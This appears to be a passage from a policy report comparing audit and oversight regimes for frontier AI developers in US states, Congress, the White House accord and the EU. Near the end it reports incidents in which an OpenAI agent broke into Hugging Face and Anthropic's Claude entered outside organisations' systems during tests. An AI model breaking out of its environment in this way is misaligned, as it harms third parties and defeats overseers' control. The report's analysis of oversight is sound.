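Virginia acted earlier in 2026 but did much less. Its bill, HB 797, would originally have had the state's information technology agency license IVOs, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The trade group Chamber of Progress opposed the bill as a broad and mandatory verification regime without clear evidence that it would improve safety. The enacted text, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), only directs a legislative commission to study whether such a framework is feasible and whether there are measurable ways to determine levels of AI risk, and to report by November 1, 2026. Fathom (2026) nonetheless welcomed Virginia as the first state to advance the IVO model through legislation. California's agency will have to answer much the same question about measuring risk by 2028 if its designations are to be meaningful.

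## Federal proposals and the White House accord with six companies

In June 2026, two members of Congress proposed to require outside reviews of large AI developers and to have a federal body license the reviewers. Illinois requires reviews but does not license reviewers, while California approves reviewers and leaves reviews optional. The two members turned part of the proposal into a bill in July. Congress has passed neither the proposal nor the bill, and the federal government's only broad arrangement for outside review is a voluntary accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September.

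### The June draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft, a text that legislators circulate before introducing a bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it. The draft is dated less than a week after the Illinois legislature finished passing its audit bill, and *A view from DC*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that it greatly expands the Illinois idea. IAPP calls the reviewers "state-licensed", but under the draft a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Department of Commerce, would license them.

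#### Licensing

An applicant for a licence as an independent verification organization (IVO) would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would get developers to fix problems, and how it would keep up with new models. The Center's director could approve the applicant only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models it reviewed reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Brundage and colleagues think that the two highest of their four levels of assurance are not yet feasible, so a strict director might find that no applicant qualifies.

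The director would have to revoke a licence if, for example, the IVO lost its independence, new technology made its methods obsolete, or models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard.

Under the standard, mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. If an IVO expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and estimates a 1 percent chance that it will cause $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. The test therefore allows more danger from more useful models, and much of the evidence about a model's usefulness would come from its developer.

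#### What IVOs would examine, and how often

Every large frontier developer would need an IVO within a year of enactment and a review every six months after that. The draft uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as Illinois. The director could order extra reviews, for instance after a serious incident.

Each review would combine a compliance audit with an adequacy review. It would have to assess each category of catastrophic risk, so good protection against biological weapons could not hide weak protection against cyberattacks.

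The IVO could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Any security rules or access limits the developer imposed would have to be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO would have to report any material limitation.

#### Reports and penalties

The IVO would send its report to the director and to any state attorney general who opted in. The draft exempts these reports from freedom-of-information requests, and the Center would publish only periodic summaries of its findings across companies.

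A developer that failed to hire an IVO, withheld access, or broke its own framework could be fined up to $1 million for each day the violation lasted. One that went a year without an IVO could owe up to $365 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The draft sets no fine for rejecting an IVO's recommendations. The developer would only have to report, within 30 days, its planned response and the IVO's opinion on whether that response was adequate.

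One clause might have weakened enforcement further. When a developer gives the Center information under the Center's list of duties, the clause bars any government from using that information to regulate the activity concerned. Those duties include receiving the results of reviews and referring violations to the Attorney General, so a developer could argue that the clause covers its own submissions.

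The draft also gave developers a year to hire a licensed IVO but set no deadline for the rules on licensing. The scheme would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it, which left time for four or five rounds of reviews.

### How the FRONTIER Act changed the plan

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on July 23, 2026, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, separates the compliance audit from the adequacy review and requires the adequacy review only of the biggest companies. All three tiers cover companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations:

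| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit, and an adequacy review by a licensed IVO at least every six months |

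Even developers in the lowest tier would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to register, publish a framework and follow it.

The spending test would cover some companies that Illinois leaves out, such as one that spent $2 billion on AI over three years and earned $100 million. It would not cover a laboratory that spent $8 billion and sold nothing, because a company must also pass the revenue test to count as a large developer. New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would cover that laboratory.

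A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system in place of the Center. The Under Secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers keep making better models with less computation, as Anthropic's December disclosure suggests they can, only Congress could extend the act to those models.

#### The yearly compliance audit

This part follows the Illinois act closely, including on the contents of the report and the developer's right to restrict note-taking. The auditor would not need a licence. It would have a right of access to staff and systems, which the Illinois act doesn't mention. It would check only whether the developer followed its own framework, while an Illinois auditor checks compliance with a whole section of state law, including a ban on misleading statements.

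In the earlier example, an Illinois auditor should report the misleading announcement about viruses, but a federal compliance auditor could ignore it. The federal bill's ban on false statements covers only the reports that developers publish on new models.

The developer would publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. Whenever it redacted a publication, it would have to send the Under Secretary the full version, so at least one official should see the whole audit report. A separate clause makes this less clear by giving the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to a redacted copy on request.

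#### The adequacy review

Suppose the developer in the example is very large, and its IVO finds the study showing that models scoring 50 percent already help beginners. The IVO recommends lowering the threshold from 60 to 45 percent:

1. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot sit on it.
2. Within 14 days, the developer replies to the IVO that it will keep the threshold at 60.
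3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion that this is inadequate.
4. By day 30, the developer sends that opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

The bill does not require anyone to publish the later opinion, so the public might learn what the IVO recommended without learning that the developer refused. Like the June draft, the bill sets no fine for refusing a recommendation.

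The Under Secretary could respond by tightening the minimum requirements for all frameworks, which the bill requires the office to set within 180 days of enactment. Illinois has no equivalent power, and developers there decide what to commit to in their frameworks. The scope of the federal power is unclear. The sponsors describe the rulemaking authority as narrow, and the bill's penalty clause for frameworks covers violations of the statutory section but does not mention the regulations.

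If the IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or in-house use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases, and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a fresh finding each time. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate breach could lead to prison. These powers are the largest addition to the June draft. They would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

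#### Repairs to the licensing scheme

The June draft required a director to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified proved unsafe. An IVO could therefore have lost its licence because a developer ignored its advice. The FRONTIER Act protects an IVO that identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, if the developer's failure to act was the cause.

The bill also sets a 180-day deadline for the licensing rules. Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one able to take on the work, so they could no longer break the law merely because no licensed IVO existed. But the bill sets no date for the first licence, so an Under Secretary who licensed nobody could postpone adequacy reviews indefinitely. Congress would at least learn of such a delay, because the GAO would report to it each year on the number, capacity and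 independence of IVOs.

Two protections from June are missing: IVOs would no longer have to assess each category of catastrophic risk separately, and their reviews would cover far fewer companies. But the scheme would not expire after three years.

### What would happen to state audit laws

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits of how they manage catastrophic risk, transparency about those risks, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law as examples of laws the bill targets.

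Illinois could argue that its audit duty is not "new", since the state enacted it before Congress acted. The summary is evidence that the sponsors meant otherwise, though a court would give the text more weight.

The preemption is also broader than the federal duties, since it protects every AI developer, including those too small for a federal audit. A company that earned $600 million last year but spent only $800 million on AI over three years would have to hire an auditor under Illinois law. The FRONTIER Act would not require this company to hire one and would stop Illinois from requiring it.

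The preemption clause also has no delayed start, so it would presumably apply on enactment, while developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework. During that year, California probably could not enforce SB 53's requirement that developers follow the frameworks they already have.

The June draft would have displaced state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, but only for three years, and it preserved state laws on activities at or after a model's deployment. Illinois could have argued that an audit of release approvals was therefore still allowed. The FRONTIER Act expressly names audits, which rules out that argument.

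States would keep some role. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive certain reports and sue under the federal act. Most of California's SB 813 and AB 1405 would probably survive, because they impose duties on auditors more than on developers. The Illinois clause that accepts equivalent federal audits would matter mainly if Congress passed the audit duty without the preemption.

### Support, objections and progress in Congress

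Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers at a roundtable in Washington that the company supports parts of the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (September 15, 2026). OpenAI had backed state laws before, but never a federal requirement for outside review. Its partial support leaves it free to oppose other provisions, such as the emergency orders.

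Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, also welcomed the bill and offered to help refine it. Fathom says it takes no corporate donations, but it may still have an interest in who gets licences, since it considers itself qualified for one.

Critics on the left are likely to object to preemption. States would lose the power to require audits even if federal officials never licensed an IVO, and nothing in the bill would restore that power. Scott Wisor, who helped shape the Illinois law, wanted outsiders to evaluate the risks themselves, and the FRONTIER Act would provide that for the biggest companies. Whether that justifies preempting the states depends mostly on how vigorously one expects the Commerce Department to use its powers.

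Conservatives and industry groups have more reason to object to the powers themselves. The Secretary could halt a company's model on a preliminary determination, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges to that step until a final order followed. TechNet's complaint that the Illinois audit is too subjective applies even more to a test that weighs a model's benefits against possible catastrophes. The bill's federal licensing and minimum rules for assessments would make IVOs more consistent but could not make that judgement objective.

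President Trump prefers not to legislate. He told reporters in September that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. If the bill is not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

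### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. Mascellino describes four layers of control that the accord calls for:

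- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking into outside systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
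- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

This arrangement resembles how public companies control their financial reporting. It could go further than the Illinois audit, because an auditor who assesses whether a control works has to examine more than paperwork. But if the company decides what counts as working, the auditor may never question whether a filter that stops 95 percent of dangerous requests is good enough.

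The accord creates no legal duties, although it allows that legislation might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as a call for the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

Trump later set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry the accord forward. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the task force has no statutory authority. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force's chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let the industry create a self-regulatory organization to set safety and security standards. Such a body might eventually give auditors a common standard, though the companies under audit would have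 a large say in writing it.

### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, 2026, the task force and the six companies agreed on some, which the White House published that evening. Stan lists them:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
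- By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The deadlines are in an awkward order. Companies are to hire their auditors a month before the internal standards are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing which standards it will audit against. The board committees are to meet by the end of January, when few auditors could have finished any substantial work, so the committees will probably have to rely on what the companies' own staff tell them.

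A company could meet the December deadline by signing an engagement letter. The published dates include no deadline for finishing the audit and do not make clear whether the company must commission another. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), the White House said the companies "will aim" to carry out the measures, and the accord has no clear penalty for missing a date.

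The accord also leaves the auditor's task open. It calls for an assessment of controls meant to monitor how models behave in "critical areas", a term that Faisal notes nobody has defined. Since the accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", one company might hire an accounting firm to inspect its approval records, while another might hire a laboratory to attack its filters. Both could claim to have complied, but their reports would be impossible to compare.

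Under the accord, the auditor reports its findings to the board committee. The reported terms include no duty to publish the findings or give them to the government, so outsiders may not be able to compare them. The FRONTIER Act would require publication of redacted adequacy reviews and let federal officials read the full versions.

Early reports of the deadlines do not name any auditor that a signatory has hired to meet them. Anthropic had promised outside compliance reviews before the accord, so it may have less to arrange than the other signatories.

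A signatory could make its promise enforceable by writing a yearly external audit, with a completion date, into the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow.

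## The EU Code of Practice: external model evaluation under a public supervisor

Like the White House accord, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they comply with a binding law, the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter normally requires outsiders to test the most advanced models before release, but it does not require an outside audit of the company that built them. The closest equivalent is supervision by the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, which has been able to demand records and impose fines since August 2026.

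### The Code and the AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. These developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Anthropic has proposed the same threshold for American law. It is a tenth of the Illinois threshold, so the Act could cover many of the 2026 Claude models that the Illinois law would not.

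Independent experts drafted the Code for the European Commission, which published it on July 10, 2025. In a statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting wrote that they had only 5 to 15 companies in mind. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or add criteria based on capability.

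According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, which the Commission says reduces paperwork and increases legal certainty. A company that has not signed has the same legal duties but must prove by other adequate means that it meets them. Meta, for instance, would have to explain how its own tests and safeguards meet the requirements of Article 55, and the Commission could disagree.

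Article 55 does not mention external evaluators, so a company outside the Code could argue that thorough internal testing is enough. The Commission would probably resist this argument. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* calls external evaluators a key element of the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk.

### How external evaluation works

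A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. The assessment always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also cover any other systemic risks the signatory identifies. For each risk, Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires independent external evaluators to test the model in addition to the signatory's own staff.

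Suppose the developer with the virus commitment wants to release a new model in Europe. It would have to:

1. Find evaluators who know about dangerous viruses and have experience of testing models. They must have their own security procedures and agree to protect confidential information.
2. Check that they are independent, which means that they do not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for their management, and that it cannot control their conclusions.
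3. Give them adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.
4. Attach any available reports from the evaluators to its Model Report, a document that explains to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable. The developer must also explain why it chose these evaluators and describe the access they had.

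The last step gives the AI Office the details about evaluators' access that California dropped from SB 53. The public may never learn them, because developers only have to publish summaries of their Model Reports, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Under the Code, a developer also may not store or analyse evaluators' questions and the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. Otherwise, the developer could train the model to do well on those particular questions.

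The independence rule does not forbid a developer from paying its evaluator. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would presumably not count as independent, but the Code sets no percentage limit. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. In July 2026 it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations, who suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office's October report gives only its current views, so developers still have to use their own judgement when choosing an evaluator.

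#### A "similarly safe" model

A developer can skip the external evaluation for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Three conditions apply:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- The developer knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

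If the reference model scored 62 percent on the virus test, a cheaper version that scores 61 percent could qualify, while a model that scores 70 percent could not. The developer makes this judgement itself and justifies it in the Model Report.

A reference model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment. However, a developer can also use any model released before the Code was published in July 2025, if the developer knows enough about that model and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. No outsider needs to have tested it. Because models have improved so much since then, this exception is useful mainly for small, cheap models, not for a developer's best one.

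The Code also lets developers disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. In theory, a developer could use each model as the reference for a slightly stronger successor, and so increase capability a lot over several models without an external test. The AI Office would have to notice the trend by comparing Model Reports.

#### No qualified evaluator

The other exemption applies if the developer looks for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still fails to appoint any. The developer must then treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in the Model Report how it searched.

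Developers could fairly often fail to find a qualified outside evaluator. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. The Code also sets no minimum fee, so a developer that offered too little money might find nobody willing to do the work. But a rule without an exemption can cause worse problems. Under New York's S. 10373, developers could not comply if the state had not accredited any verifiers in time. The Code instead allows a developer that finds no evaluator to release its model, and leaves the AI Office to judge whether the developer searched seriously.

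#### Testing after release

Once a model is on the market, developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Evaluators get access to the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Developers publish their criteria for selecting applicants.

Under the Code, developers may not retaliate against an evaluator for publishing unwelcome findings, as long as the evaluator follows basic rules such as not using its access to endanger the public. Developers can usually delay publication by at most 30 business days. Outsiders therefore have a better chance of being heard than under the Illinois act, under which the developer redacts and publishes the audit report.

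### What outsiders must check about the company

The chapter has a good deal to say about risk governance, but it mostly asks the company to check itself.

A signatory must assess its framework at least every 12 months once its model is on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is failing or that staff are not following it. It must judge whether the framework is adequate for the risks of its models, now and over the next year, and identify any instances in which it did not follow the framework, and why. The assessment therefore covers both adequacy and compliance, which is more than Illinois requires, but the developer conducts it and no outsider has to confirm the result.

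In the earlier example, the risk officer signed three days after a release. The company's own assessment should record that lapse and, if it could happen again, include a plan to prevent it. External evaluators would miss the lapse because they test only the model.

The chapter also requires companies to divide responsibility for systemic risk among specific people:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees risk management.
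- Executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and may not also be in charge of research or products.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the company's processes are adequate.

A company that adopts this structure, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly. The chapter mentions third-party auditors of governance only in its description of the last role, which calls for external assurance "as appropriate" and lists auditors among those who may take part "if available". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so the AI Office could argue that a company with a weak internal audit team needs an outside auditor, while a company with a strong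 team could reasonably answer that it does not need one.

The chapter's security provisions come closer to an outside review of the company. They call for regular independent security reviews, again "as appropriate", if the developer's own expertise is inadequate. Developers can instead use a different safeguard that achieves the same purpose. If an independent reviewer writes a report, the developer must provide that report along with the Model Report, subject to confidentiality agreements.

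| Subject of the check | Who carries it out | Does the Code require an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do, and whether its safeguards work | The developer's staff and external evaluators | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| Whether the framework is good enough | The developer | No |
| Whether the developer followed its framework | The developer | No |
| Whether the board can rely on the company's risk processes | Internal audit or an equivalent | Only "as appropriate" |
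| Whether security measures work | The developer's staff or independent reviewers | Only if internal expertise is inadequate, and "as appropriate" |

The Code therefore requires outside review of most new frontier models but largely lets each company decide whether to have outsiders review the company itself. A signatory could do everything the Code strictly requires without hiring the kind of auditor that Illinois will require from 2028.

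The AI Office can fill part of this gap. Signatories must send it their unredacted frameworks, and any updates, within five business days of approving them. They must also keep track of their processes and key decisions so they can prove on request that they followed the Code. The Office could therefore ask for the risk officer's approval and compare its date with the release date. It could also ask why the virus threshold is 60 percent, since the framework must justify the developer's criteria for acceptable risk. But the Office can choose whether to make these checks, whereas an Illinois auditor will have to conduct a review every year.

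### How the drafts changed

The first draft of the Code appeared in November 2024 and the third in March 2025. According to the European Commission, the March draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk. The final chapter has ten, partly because some commitments were merged, but the duty to bring in outsiders also became narrower. The March draft called for independent external assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations. The final text requires only the evaluations.

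Under the March wording, an outside assessor could have gone beyond the virus score and judged whether the threshold and the filter left an acceptable amount of risk, which would have been close to an adequacy review. Under the final Code, the evaluators report their findings, and the developer decides what those findings mean for the release. The developer must tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluators' input influenced the decision, but it does not have to follow their advice.

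The drafters also dropped key performance indicators, which are measurable targets for checking whether a company is keeping its commitments. They included none in the March draft, wrote that none should be expected in the final version, and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. Targets would have been easier for an outside auditor to check than a requirement to do what is "appropriate", so without them the Code depends more on a supervisor who can interpret it.

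It is unclear who secured the narrower duty. The chairs write that developers, civil society groups and independent experts all commented on the drafts, and that they themselves faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. The legal constraints are a plausible explanation, because Article 55 requires model evaluation but not company audits, and a code meant to show compliance with a law cannot easily require much more than the law does.

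The chairs pressed the Commission for several things the Code could not provide. They wanted regular reviews of the chapter, for instance every two years, and a protected channel for whistleblowers. They also wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, with better pay and faster hiring, because companies and the UK's AI Security Institute compete for the same experts.

### The AI Office's powers

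The duties of general-purpose model developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents and information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while Illinois could fine it $1 million for a first violation. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to provide information or access, which the Illinois act does not list as a violation.

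The fines are for breaking the Act, and the Code is only one way to comply with it. If a signatory skipped an external evaluation without an exemption, the Commission would still have to show that the company had violated Article 55 before fining it.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, 2026, sets out how the Office can examine a model. The Office can demand access to the source code, the model's weights and the computers that run it, and this access can match or exceed what the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the examiners did, where that is needed to keep the evaluation confidential. No American law or bill discussed so far gives a reviewer such detailed rights over a model. But the access rules do not mention staff interviews, so the Office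 would probably have to study a company's governance mainly through documents.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. They are separate from the external evaluators whom developers hire under the Code, and the Commission treated the two groups separately when it began work on qualifications. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff or funding, and any contract with an AI developer during at least the previous 12 months. The rule makes sense, but it could count against many of the most experienced testers, who learned by working for developers. The Commission can also draw on members of its scientific panel, most of whom it says work in academia.

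A developer can object to an expert if it gives reasons. It also has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before it can be fined. In an urgent case involving a risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market after only a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law. The FRONTIER Act would give the US Secretary of Commerce a similar power if Congress passed it.

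The Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, about a third of the number the Code's chairs had recommended for the AI safety unit.

### Enforcement since August 2026

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could provide evidence of a company's internal conduct that no model test would reveal.

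Two incidents from the summer soon dominated its work: an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases.

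In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Office had asked developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The Office is thus checking the part of the Code that covers external evaluation, but it has not published the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews reporting that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

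Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). There is no sign so far that the Commission has fined a developer or ordered one to withdraw a model under these powers.

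The AI Omnibus, a later law amending the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the powers over general-purpose models took effect on the original date. In October 2026 the Commission was still citing the Code's provisions on external evaluators.

The Act's exemption for research is a more serious obstacle. Both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

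The Code gives the Commission some support. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed a chapter that calls for risk assessment throughout a model's development, including before release, and for isolated environments that keep models from escaping. Signatories also agree to submit an initial report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, so these commitments will help the Commission only if the Act covers internal testing.

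If the Commission opens proceedings, it will have to examine how the two companies judged the risks of their own tests, who approved the tests and what precautions the companies took. A public authority would then be reviewing the companies' risk governance only after something had gone wrong.

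## Audits of large online platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), already combines yearly private audits with a public authority that can impose fines. Companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok have published audits under it since late 2024, and the third round is now being published. The risks it covers, which include illegal goods, harm to children and interference in elections, differ from those in frontier AI laws. But platforms, like frontier developers, must assess and reduce broad risks from systems that outsiders cannot fully see.

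Auditors have found many breaches of the DSA's more specific rules. They have mostly checked procedures when auditing the risk duties, and they have often declined to give a conclusion where the European Commission was investigating.

### What the DSA requires

The audit duty applies to services that the Commission designates as "very large" because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the providers of these services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers all their due-diligence duties under the Act, from writing clear terms of service to keeping a public database of advertisements. Of these duties, the closest to those in frontier AI laws are assessing systemic risks each year (Article 34) and taking measures to reduce them (Article 35).

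Article 37 limits whom a platform can hire:

- The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and may not do so for 12 months afterwards.
- It may not audit the same platform under the DSA for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee may not depend on the result.

The first rule still allows a firm to advise the platform on unrelated matters such as tax. The rotation rule will have no effect until the 2030s, because the first audits took place in 2024.

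A platform must give its auditor access to all relevant data and to its premises, and must answer oral and written questions.

The auditor must reach reasonable assurance and give a conclusion on each duty. The conclusion can be positive, negative, or positive with comments, which means the platform complied but the auditor suggests improvements. Under the European Commission's audit regulation, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor that cannot reach a conclusion must explain why.

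The results then become public in stages:

1. The auditor delivers its report. Unless the opinion is positive, the report must recommend specific measures and a time frame for them.
2. Within a month, the platform writes an audit implementation report. It must adopt the recommendations or explain why it will not, and describe any alternative measures.
3. Within three months of receiving the audit, the platform publishes the audit, its reply and its own risk assessment. It may redact sensitive passages, but the Commission and the national regulator receive the full versions.

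A negative opinion does not by itself lead to a fine. The Commission must first establish a breach through its own investigation, and can then fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

### Who audited whom, and what they concluded

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Among the social media services, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X was the exception and hired FTI Consulting, according to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025).

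KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. KPMG has an interest in the subject as a DSA auditor, but its figures come from published reports:

| Result | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
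| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Readers learn very little from the overall opinion, because almost every service fails. In its reply to the 2025 audits, Google pointed out that EY had found its five services compliant on 331 of 352 duties, yet a single failure was enough for a negative overall opinion. Auditors also applied the rule inconsistently. In 2025, X's auditor reached no negative conclusions but still gave a negative overall opinion because it could not judge ten duties. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram faced the same problem but gave no overall opinion.

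The conclusions on individual duties are more useful. Platforms must tell people who report illegal content, without undue delay, what they decided and how to challenge the decision. The share of services that failed this duty rose from 15 percent in 2024 to 43 percent in 2025. Over the same period, negative conclusions on the transparency of recommender systems (the software that chooses what users see) fell to zero. Better compliance or gentler auditing could explain the general improvement, but the sharp rise in failures on notifications suggests that auditors were not simply becoming more lenient.

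The percentages in the last three rows are also calculated only from the duties on which auditors gave a conclusion, so they leave out many of the duties under investigation.

### How auditors handled the risk duties

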